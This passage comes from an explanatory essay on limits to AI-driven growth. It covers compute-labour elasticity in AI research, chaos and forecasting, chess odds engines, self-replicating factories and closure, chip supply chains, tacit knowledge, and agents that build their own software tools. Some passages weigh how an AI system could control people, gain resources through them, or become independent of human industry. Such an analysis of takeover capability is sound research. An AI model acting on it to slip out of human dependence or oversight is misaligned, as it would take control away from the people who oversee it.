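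A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same while computation becomes ten times cheaper, and firms respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The relative price of computation fell tenfold and its use rose a hundredfold, so σ is 2. But suppose the largest models also need 100 times as much computation as before. Each frontier-size experiment then costs ten times as much, and each researcher still runs the same number, so σ is 0 when use is measured in experiments.

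The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research computation to training computation for only one firm in one year, when OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research as on training. They applied this ratio to every firm and year. If the true ratio differed from this one but was constant, the estimates would not change, because the error would only shift the constant in the equation. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio there means assuming that the number of experiments a firm could run never changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. That is a ratio of nine, not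 a third, although the two figures may not count the same things.

Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of computation differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 means that the gain from unlimited thinking would have a ceiling, although at α = 0.5 that ceiling would be more than 300-fold. The margin of error includes 1, so it is unclear from the data whether there is a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

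### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

The dispute depends partly on whether researchers need frontier-size experiments, which Josephson identifies in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* as a key disagreement about how fast AI software could improve. If a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, a clever researcher can test hundreds of ideas with little computation. But some methods do not carry over this way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computation but relatively small ones when they use little. A researcher who tested it only on small models might have rejected it.

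Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that frontier-size experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. Researchers may never have needed them, or a growing number of researchers may have made up for the shortage. Either explanation counts against an elasticity near zero. But researchers may instead have been the scarcer input all along, in which case the shortage of experiments has yet to matter.

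Forethought also doubts that economists' estimates from other industries apply. Estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives ceilings between 2-fold and 100-fold. A well-known estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing gives a ceiling of about 5-fold. But the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in these studies, and a forecast about AI has to extrapolate to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever is plentiful.

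According to Forethought, an AI laboratory can shrink its experiments, design them better and stop failures early, while a washing-machine factory cannot save much by planning better. Forethought therefore estimates that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32-fold. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and is based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

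The formula also describes output at one moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the formula omits the ideas that accumulate from one period to the next. If researchers find an algorithm that halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments next year, which in effect doubles *C* and the ceiling. The ceiling rises this way if researchers keep testing models of the same ability, but not if they must always test near the frontier, because a better algorithm also makes the frontier models more capable and the number of frontier-size experiments stays the same.

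### Slow gains without a ceiling

An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling, but thinking can still be a poor replacement for computation. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computation. If σ is 1 and companies spend sensibly, thinking has a weight of only one-third, so 1,000 times more thinking speeds up research tenfold. Their estimates of how strongly research effort improves AI software had pointed towards growth that feeds on itself. Accounting for fixed computation this way cuts those estimates to a third of their original values, which puts all of them below the level needed for such growth.

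Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times more computation might make the programme about five times faster. The formula gives a similar figure, 4.6, with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of two-thirds on computation. By contrast, Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that faster thinking would help AI research far more than faster computers would. AI research has come to rely much more on large experiments since then, which may explain part of the difference.

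The choice of elasticity also matters for science as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines thinking with physical labour and equipment, and assumes an elasticity of 1. Suppose thinking has a weight of 0.6. Then 1,000 times as much thinking would make research 63 times as productive if the elasticity is 1, but only about 15 times as productive if it is 0.8. With an elasticity of 0.8, no amount of extra thinking could make research more than 39 times as productive.

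### More thinking or better thinking

These models treat thinking as a quantity, which suits some kinds of work better than others. Ten clerks can file ten times as many letters as one, but Astra's repeated attempts left most of the Erdős problems unsolved. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the usual model absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

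Forethought expects more from AI than the economic estimates suggest, because those estimates measure the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of smarter ones. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researcher quality matters a lot even within the human range.

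Even excellent researchers can progress only so fast when work must happen in sequence. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many researchers as good as Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The usual model has no such limit, so it becomes unreliable when research labour grows very fast.

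Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Its elasticity is between different research tasks, not between researchers and experiments. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the economy and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 plausible. If people alone can do a share *h* of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most

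*h*^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could produce by themselves. With σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks, about 370 when it can do 90 per cent, and over 100,000 when it can do 99 per cent. A low elasticity matters less and less as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the exact elasticity would remove only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed chips and staff. The model leaves out the computation that experiments use, however, so it does not settle the question that Whitfill and Wu studied.

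Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research, instead of using the formula. They calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate by itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and they think this figure has been rising. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments, in which a company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare what they discover. This would avoid the guesswork about past prices and wages, although only a few companies have enough chips to test the results at full scale.

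### When thinking can replace the experiment itself

Mathematics is the extreme case, because it needs no laboratory and better thinking can replace almost every other input.

In principle, thinking could largely replace experiments in AI research, because those experiments are themselves calculations. Forethought gives the toy example of an unlimited number of AI systems running an experiment by thinking through a neural network's arithmetic. Nobody would do this in practice, because it would take far more computation than running the experiment directly.

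Someone has to measure living cells before an agent can calculate the result of an experiment on them. An agent that knew the cells' state and the rules they follow could simulate the experiment instead of performing it. Approximate measurements may be good enough for many materials and molecules, but for some systems they are not, however good the simulation.

### Chaos

Amodei's list of limits on intelligence included chaos, the exponential growth of small errors. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argue that chaos keeps performance on some tasks low, however intelligent the agent. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations predict the weather less well than a guess based on the local historical climate.

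Suppose the first measurement has an error ε, and the error grows as ε*e*^(λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ is the rate of growth. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which happens at

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Making the measurement *k* times more precise adds (ln *k*)/λ to this time, so an agent has to multiply its precision by the same factor for each extra day.

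A simple chaotic system shows why thinking cannot always replace measurement. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step multiplies that number by ten and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.314159, it moves to 0.14159, then 0.4159. Each step removes the first decimal digit, so a measurement of six digits gives some information about the next five states but none about the sixth. Better reasoning cannot recover digits that were never measured, so predicting six steps further requires six more digits and an instrument a million times more precise.

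Better instruments eventually reach a limit too, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out measuring a particle's position and momentum exactly at the same time. In a system where errors grow tenfold every second, an error as wide as an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to a centimetre in eight seconds.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Past records show roughly how often it rains in July, even though nobody can forecast rain on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson note that researchers can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system reliably, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In more complicated cases, the statistics also change unpredictably.

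Human brains may also be hard to predict. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable is unknown. If it does, it would be harder for an AI system to control someone precisely over the long term. This would only slightly limit its ability to get resources through other people, since a shopkeeper can sell bread without predicting what each customer will say.

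### Acting without a long forecast

The shopkeeper illustrates a more general reply, that controlling a system is usually easier than predicting it. A pool player cannot calculate where every ball will stop after the opening shot, but she doesn't have to, because she can look at the table before she plays again.

In the digit example, suppose an agent can measure the state to within 0.001 at every step and push it back towards a target. The error grows tenfold, to 0.01, before the next correction removes most of it, so the agent can hold the system near the target indefinitely. Without corrections, the same measurement would be useless after three steps. The agent needs only one new digit of information per step to keep up with the growing error.

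Under this reply, the agent depends less on thinking and more on equipment. It needs sensors that keep working and a way to push the system hard enough and soon enough. A thermostat has both for the air in a room, but nobody has both for a hurricane. An agent that cannot steer the system can still prepare for several outcomes, as a farmer does by storing grain, but this uses resources that a perfect forecast would have saved.

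Most experiments are necessary for reasons other than chaos. A new alloy or drug may behave in a regular way that nobody has worked out yet. In these cases the agent lacks a fact or a good enough theory, and better thinking may reduce the number of tests it needs.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, offer a way to measure how far skill can make up for missing material. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

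An older argument used this to show that even superhuman skill has narrow limits. Chess ratings predict results from the difference between two players, so that a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw a half. If a top engine has a rating of 3,500 and each missing pawn costs it about 200 points, it should play at about 1,700 without its queen. Against a grandmaster rated 2,500, it would score about 1 per cent.

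Engines trained for odds games have done far better than this, at least in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) rated its engine at 2,000 to 2,700 when it played without a queen, depending on how much time the players had. Without a knight, the engine played at least as well as a strong grandmaster.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, tried three handicaps. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds engines, gives the results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

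| Engine's missing piece | Kind of game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Bullet | Drawn match |

Blitz games give each player a few minutes, and bullet games usually about one. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) reports that Nakamura scored 12.5 per cent in the knight match, much better than other top grandmasters did against the same version. He could take White in eight of the fourteen rook games, which gave him the first move as well as the extra rook.

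In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 games against an engine that gave up its queen for the opponent's knight, a handicap of about six pawns. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that, with three minutes for the whole game, the engine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. In more than 400 games at this speed, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong achieved a winning score, 20–14 overall after a losing first day. The engine ran on a home computer and took one to two seconds per move.

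These results depend heavily on how little time the humans had. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second per move added over a minute to a three-minute game. The engine's performance rating was more than 100 points higher at the faster speeds, and Kaufman is sure that it would do noticeably worse with each extra minute. If more time lowers the rating of the engine without its queen to 2,000, the bottom of the earlier range, it should score about 5 per cent against a grandmaster rated 2,500. The older argument may therefore be nearly right about slow chess, even though it was badly wrong about fast chess.

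Part of the improvement came from training for human opponents. An ordinary engine assumes strong replies, so without its queen it finds only losing moves. The odds engines learned by playing against programs that imitate human players, according to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post that analyses Lichess games. They look for positions in which people make mistakes. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often closed the position, so that its opponent could not see how to win without giving material back.

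People can also learn to play against the engine. One commenter on the same post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat an engine without bishops or knights on about his tenth attempt. He traded pieces until the engine had so few moves left that he could check each one. Another commenter, a strong amateur, needed about 70 games to score above 50 per cent against the engine without its queen. According to the post, its data probably overstate Leela's strength, since people tend to move on once they start winning and to play too fast against a fast opponent.

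All these recoveries require a mistake by the other side. A player with an extra queen who made no errors would win every time, whatever the engine did. The results therefore apply most to an agent that competes or bargains with people, particularly people who have to decide quickly. An agent that needs 7 units of iron and has 5 can't make up the shortage at the furnace, but it might get the other 2 from a careless merchant.

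## Whether a small set of tools can make all the others

An agent that buys its iron from merchants can grow only as much as their supply allows. To stop depending on them, it would need a set of tools that can make every tool it uses, including their own replacements. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that such a set is logically possible. His argument does not establish whether one can be made from steel, copper and silicon, or how small it could be.

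### Von Neumann's universal constructor

Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine avoids a common objection to such machines. The objection is that the machine would need a complete description of itself, and because the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, discusses the objection and describes the design.

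His machine consists of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a set of instructions. The constructor builds whatever machine the instructions describe, and the copier duplicates the instructions without acting on them. If the instructions describe a constructor, a copier and a controller, the machine can reproduce in three steps:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
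2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the instructions.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The instructions don't have to describe themselves, because the copier can duplicate them without interpreting them. As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains, the machine has to use the instructions both as a plan and as an object to copy. Living cells do the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy before they divide.

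*From Idea to Reality* traces the idea of a self-copying machine that is also a general-purpose factory back to von Neumann. If the machine's instructions include a description of a jig, it makes a jig along with its copy. Von Neumann thought that simple machines can only make things simpler than themselves, but that a sufficiently complex machine could build its equal, or something more complex, given long enough instructions.

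### What the proof takes for granted

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966, after his death, von Neumann imagines his universal constructor floating in a large container with a "practically unlimited supply" of parts. It picks up parts and joins them, so it never has to mine or refine anything. It is universal only in the sense that it can build anything made of those kinds of parts. Deutsch's universal constructor, which could perform any possible task, would have to do much more.

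Von Neumann warned that the result depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are too complex, the problem becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. If the parts are single atoms, the problem becomes hopelessly detailed.

He described the floating machine only informally. His rigorous proof concerns a grid of squares, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Building a machine there means switching squares from a blank state to active ones. Blank squares are everywhere and take no effort to obtain, and the rules never fail.

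In another lecture in the same book, von Neumann explained why failures of real components matter, using the example of a nervous system with 10 billion neurons that each act ten times a second. Over 60 years, they have about 2 × 10²⁰ chances to fail. If any single failure were fatal, neurons could fail no more than about once in 2 × 10²⁰ actions, and he doubted that they are anywhere near that reliable. He concluded that organisms survive because they can correct or bypass most of their faults. A set of tools that has to last would similarly need tools for inspection and repair.

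### Closure

Closure, the share of its own parts and inputs that a system can make, comes in three kinds, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, take from the NASA study:

- *Matter closure* means that the system can obtain and shape all the materials it consists of.
- *Energy closure* means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build itself.
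- *Information closure* means that it can control every step of the work.

A factory on the Moon that people steer from Earth could have matter and energy closure but would lack information closure.

The NASA team also asked whether a system can make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A workshop that can make bearings still makes them too slowly if it produces ten a year while its machines wear out twenty.

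Adding a machine to make a missing part can leave new parts missing, because the machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires, on average, 0.5 new kinds in the machines that make it. Those 500 new kinds require 250 more, and so on, for a total of 1,000/(1 − 0.5) = 2,000. The total is 10,000 if each kind requires 0.9 new kinds, and has no limit if each requires 1 or more.

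Freitas and Merkle point out that American factories, taken together, can make more factories, so the list does end somewhere. But this set of tools is enormous, and it needs people to operate it. Freitas and Merkle count it as self-replicating whoever controls it, which is reasonable for their purpose, but self-sufficient AI would also have to do the workers' jobs. Their other example is computer viruses, which they cite as proof that full information closure is possible. This is weak evidence for factories, because a virus only has to get a working computer to copy a file, while a factory's control system has to detect when a drill breaks.

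Their example of a single site is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. They say it made nearly all the parts of its cars. However, to replace itself, a car plant would have to make presses and lathes as well as cars. River Rouge therefore came close to closure for its cars, but that is little evidence about whether it could make its own machines.

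Freitas and Gilbreath report an argument that a finite set of machines must be enough to make all the others, because existing machines contain finitely many kinds of part and one machine can often make several kinds. The argument is correct, but a finite set can still be huge. They acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

### The arithmetic of imported parts

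Engineers call parts a system cannot make for itself *vitamins*, after the nutrients a body needs but cannot produce. Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which concluded that factories could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed in certain applications.

If a system makes a share *c* of its own mass, each tonne of imported parts supports

1/(1 − *c*)

tonnes of machinery. At 96 per cent closure, that is 25 tonnes. Once the system has used up its imported parts, it stops growing until more arrive, however much ore and sunlight it has.

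Suppose a 100-tonne factory with 96 per cent closure could double every year. It needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year, but this requirement doubles along with the factory. If suppliers send only 4 tonnes every year, the factory gains 100 tonnes a year, so it grows linearly instead of exponentially.

| Year | Machinery if imports keep up (tonnes) | Imports needed that year (tonnes) | Machinery with 4 tonnes of imports a year (tonnes) |
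|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 | 600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 1,100 |

Wear makes the limit stricter. If machines last ten years and nobody can reuse their imported parts, importing 4 tonnes of parts a year can never support more than 1,000 tonnes of machinery.

The system can escape this limit by raising its closure. Going from 96 to 98 per cent doubles the machinery that each tonne of imports supports, and going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it again. The simple model in *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) starts with equipment that cannot fully copy itself and reaches full closure with as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years. At a constant 96 per cent, 12 tonnes of parts would support only 300 tonnes of machinery.

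On Earth, a system can also sell some of its output to buy more parts. It can grow exponentially this way as long as its suppliers can expand at the same rate. An agent in an industrial economy may therefore be able to grow a lot with low closure, although it will still depend on people.

Designers can create this dependence on purpose. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes systems that, for safety, lack some essential part or control function, so they cannot copy themselves without outside help.

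### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Some elements are much scarcer than others. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. For a given element, the amount is

*R* = *O*/(*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the share that the factory manages to extract, which the team put at 93 per cent. The soil is 13.2 per cent iron, so machinery that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If the machinery is just 1 per cent copper, it needs about 750 kilograms.

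In the team's calculations, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil gave over 90 per cent closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms for one using the 84 elements of American industry. Avoiding rare elements therefore greatly reduces the soil needed. The calculations cover only the supply of elements, not the work of turning silicon into a processor.

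Light, complex parts can also require heavy equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote a researcher's remark that microchips top everyone's list of vitamins because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of machinery. Suppose a 100-tonne factory needs 10 kilograms of chips for each copy of itself, and a chip plant weighs 1,000 tonnes. If the factory had to copy the chip plant too, it would have to build 11 times as much to avoid importing 0.01 per cent of its mass. High closure is easier for a large industry than for a small set of tools because many factories can share the same equipment. If 10,000 such factories shared one chip plant with enough capacity, the plant would add only 0.1 per cent to their total mass.

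Freitas and Merkle argue that molecular machines would avoid this problem. They cite a design for a robot arm of about 4 million atoms, which would place a million atoms per second and so handle its own mass in four seconds. The arm exists only as a design, and factories would need a way to build the first one.

### How machine tools became more precise

The history of machine tools shows that accuracy need not fall each time tools are used to make other tools. If it did, a self-copying workshop would soon produce junk. In the 1770s, John Wilkinson built a machine that bored iron cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine. Watt's business partner reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. By the mid-nineteenth century, good workshops could work to thousandths of an inch, using tools descended from much cruder ones.

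One of their methods produces a flat surface without a flat surface to copy. A worker takes three metal plates, coats one with dye and presses it against another. The dye marks the high spots, and he scrapes them off. He repeats this with every pair until all three plates fit one another. Two plates can fit perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three cannot. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of the bulges, with hollows as negative numbers, the plates fit when

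*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0,

and the only solution is that all three are zero. Turning the plates between comparisons removes twists as well. The worker can then use the flat plates to check other tools.

General-purpose machine tools can also make a wide range of things. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe an automated system at Ingersoll-Rand in which six computer-controlled machines, with about 500 interchangeable cutting tools, could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it during each shift. This supports the idea that a fairly small set of tools can shape most metal parts, although a complete set has to do more than shape metal.

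### A printer and a toaster

The RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, was an attempt to build a machine that makes many of its own parts. It printed plastic brackets and connectors for new printers, but people had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and screws and assemble each printer. Project Dyson, an online collection of plans for industry in space, gives the RepRap's closure (the share of itself that it can make) as about 50 per cent, counting only structural parts. This figure is rough and would be different if measured by mass or cost. RepRaps still spread to thousands of users within a few years, because motors and electronics were cheap and easy to buy.

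In 2009 the designer Thomas Thwaites took apart a toaster that cost £3.94 and found about 400 parts made of more than 100 materials. He decided to build his own from raw materials instead of bought parts, and cut the list to five: steel, mica, copper, plastic and nickel. Modern metallurgy books gave him little help with smelting iron at home, and a sixteenth-century one gave him more. His first furnace produced brittle metal, so he finished the smelting in a microwave oven. He couldn't get crude oil to make plastic, so he melted down waste plastic, and he got his nickel from commemorative coins. After nine months and nearly £1,200, he plugged the toaster in, and the heating element melted within seconds.

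Thwaites was one person with little money and no training in metallurgy, so his failure is weak evidence of what an expert team could do. It does show how much even a cheap product depends on other industries. Cutting the number of materials from 100 to five made the project manageable but the toaster much worse.

### A machine shop in a cubic metre

The engineer Carl Feynman has proposed a more capable small system called an Autofac. It is a metal shed about a metre wide that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI system in a distant data centre runs it. Someone feeds in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac turns it into a second Autofac.

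Feynman estimates that this would take about five weeks. He starts from a guess that a machinist would need a year to build a full-sized machine shop. Tools a fifth of the size have a fifth as far to move, so at the same speed they finish in a fifth of the time. The robot works four times faster because it doesn't rest, but its clumsiness halves its speed. The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year. Feynman checked the one-year figure with one professional machinist, which he calls weak evidence.

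By weight, the inputs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including the electronics. He based these shares on the American economy as a whole. If the Autofacs could build a steel mill and make their own lubricant, each kilogram of the remaining parts would support 50 kilograms of machinery. His plan for a billion Autofacs would still need about a billion starter packs, each weighing roughly a kilogram. That is about a million tonnes of wire, abrasives, electronics and other parts that somebody else would have to make.

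The Autofac would draw 3 kilowatts continuously, so making each copy would take about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, or 50 for each kilogram of machine. This is more than ten times the energy needed to make and roll the steel. Feynman suggests that the Autofacs could build windmills, but he overestimates the benefit of tall ones. One critic calculated that power rises with the height to the power of about 2.4, so a windmill twice as tall would produce about five times the power. Feynman uses an exponent of five, which would give 32 times.

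Other engineers raised more basic objections in a discussion of the proposal:

- Feynman may underestimate how much of the work goes into the 2 per cent. He agrees that these parts are worth far more per kilogram than the steel.
- A modern shop depends on hard carbide cutting tools. Feynman would use hardened steel instead, which an Autofac could soften, recut and harden again. A critic answered that the steel he has in mind contains uncommon metals.
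- Specialists use plastic and carbide because they are cheaper overall, so a factory that avoids them should be less efficient. Feynman accepts some loss of efficiency in exchange for faster copying, provided that the output is still worth more than the inputs.
- Full automation is hard. One engineer's former company had tried for over a decade, and its machines could often run unattended for six hours or more, but they still needed people.

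The objection about automation depends most on the state of AI, and it may weaken as robots improve. Better control software would help less with the 2 per cent, because an Autofac has no tools for making chips. One engineer thinks the general idea has been technically feasible for decades, with people operating the machines remotely and supplying the electronics, but says it has never been able to compete on cost.

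### Machines that make chips

The most advanced chip plants depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has long been the only seller of lithography systems that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. In these systems, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Ordinary lenses would absorb it, so extremely smooth mirrors direct the light instead. Each system contains more than 100,000 parts. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser, respectively.

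An agent building such a machine by itself would also need the tools that Zeiss uses to polish and measure mirrors, and the tools that make those tools. Lithography is one of many steps in a chip plant, which also needs very pure chemicals and extremely clean air.

As with the toaster, an agent could make chips with fewer tools if it accepted lower quality. Older designs require simpler lithography, and a motor controller does not need the latest processor. But AI systems running on old chips would need many more of them, and far more electricity, to do the same amount of computation.

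### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

*Tacit knowledge* is unwritten skill that people gain from practice. Cotra and Lee discussed whether lacking it would stop AI systems from running an industry whose machines they already controlled. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

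Chip industry practice gives this argument some support. Intel's Copy Exactly policy required a new plant to reproduce an existing one in great detail, because engineers could not always tell which differences would matter. With a complete written account of the process, they would have had less need to copy everything.

Cotra first replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work before anyone needs them to do it alone, because automating it is profitable. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results, could teach skills that workers cannot put into words. This seems most likely for tasks inside chip plants, where demand is high. Collier, the moderator, points out that the incentive may be weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain. These suppliers matter because a plant can stop when it lacks even a minor chemical, just as it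 can when it lacks a mirror.

Her second reply is that a generally intelligent system could relearn what was lost. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. People first acquired the knowledge this way, so it is possible, but how long it takes depends on how the experiments are run. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to pass through a plant, so an agent that learned only from finished chips, one batch after another, would get about 40 attempts in ten years. It could learn much faster by testing single steps and trying different settings on many wafers at once. The surviving machines might also hold records of past settings.

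A direct test would be to give an AI system a retired chip line and its manuals, with no help from the former staff, and time how long it took to make working chips. Success would be strong evidence against Lee's argument as it applies to that line, though the system would still be using machines and chemicals made by people.

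## Software tools that AI agents write for themselves

A chip plant takes years to build, but an agent that can run code can write a new software tool in minutes and copy it for almost nothing. If AI systems can do more by building their own tools, the effect should appear in software first. Researchers have tested this by letting language models write functions, short programs with a name and defined inputs, and measuring how much the functions help.

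### The actions open to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To read a file, send an email or move a robot arm, it has to call a tool. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the set of actions open to an agent as

*A* = (*D* × *U*) ∪ {Finish(*y*)},

where *D* is its list of tools, *U* the inputs they accept and *y* a final answer. At each step, the agent either calls a tool with suitable inputs or stops and gives its answer. If its only tool searches for flights, it can look up any route but cannot book a seat.

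In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein of the UK AI Security Institute gives the example of ChatGPT, which can read a user's Google Drive only if the user provides a way in. The user can turn on a Drive tool, supply a browser and a password, or give ChatGPT an access token (a digital key) and let it run code. Stein collected 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do, and human experts checked a sample.

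| Kind of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching the internet | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Running a calculator or simulation | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Editing a file or sending money | 36% | 65% |

The number of published tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent, mainly because developers adopted tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Downloads are only a rough measure of use because they count installations, whether or not an agent ever calls the tool. Stein also had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages in which developers publish tools.

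AI systems already help write many of these tools. The share of new packages with signs of AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Stein could detect only assistance that left a label in a project's history. But this does not mean that agents are making tools for themselves, since a person may have decided what to build and asked a coding agent to write it.

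### From a repeated need to a stored function

An agent that makes its own tools has to notice that it keeps needing the same operation, write a function for it, and test the function. It then stores the function with a description so that it can find and reuse the function when it needs that operation again.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) divides the work of making and using tools among several language models. A dispatcher compares each request with the descriptions of the stored functions. If one fits, the dispatcher passes the request to a tool user, which can be a cheap model. If none fits, it saves the request until it has enough similar ones for a tool maker to write a new function. With GPT-4 as the maker and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the user, the system did about as well as with GPT-4 in both roles and cost less to run.

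Two other systems from 2023 used the same idea. CREATOR had a model write a general tool and then apply it to the problem, which beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning on mathematics and table problems. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, built a library of programs for skills such as mining and crafting, and found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. Later systems added better ways to search and check a library, and Xu and colleagues describe a system that writes and checks new tools during a task.

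*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tool-making in daily use at Amazon, where an agent diagnoses alarms at a warehouse loading dock. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 questions and 19 possible actions. It used to write new code to answer each question at every alarm, even though neither the question nor the database had changed. It now uses stored functions.

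One question is whether a collector belt is empty enough for the warehouse to reduce staff. The path from this request to a function goes as follows:

1. The procedure asks for an average reading from each quarter of the belt, over the five minutes up to its latest reading. It excludes readings more than ten minutes old.
2. An agent answers the question for three past cases by writing ordinary code. The record of these runs shows the names and formats of the data, and whether each answer was right.
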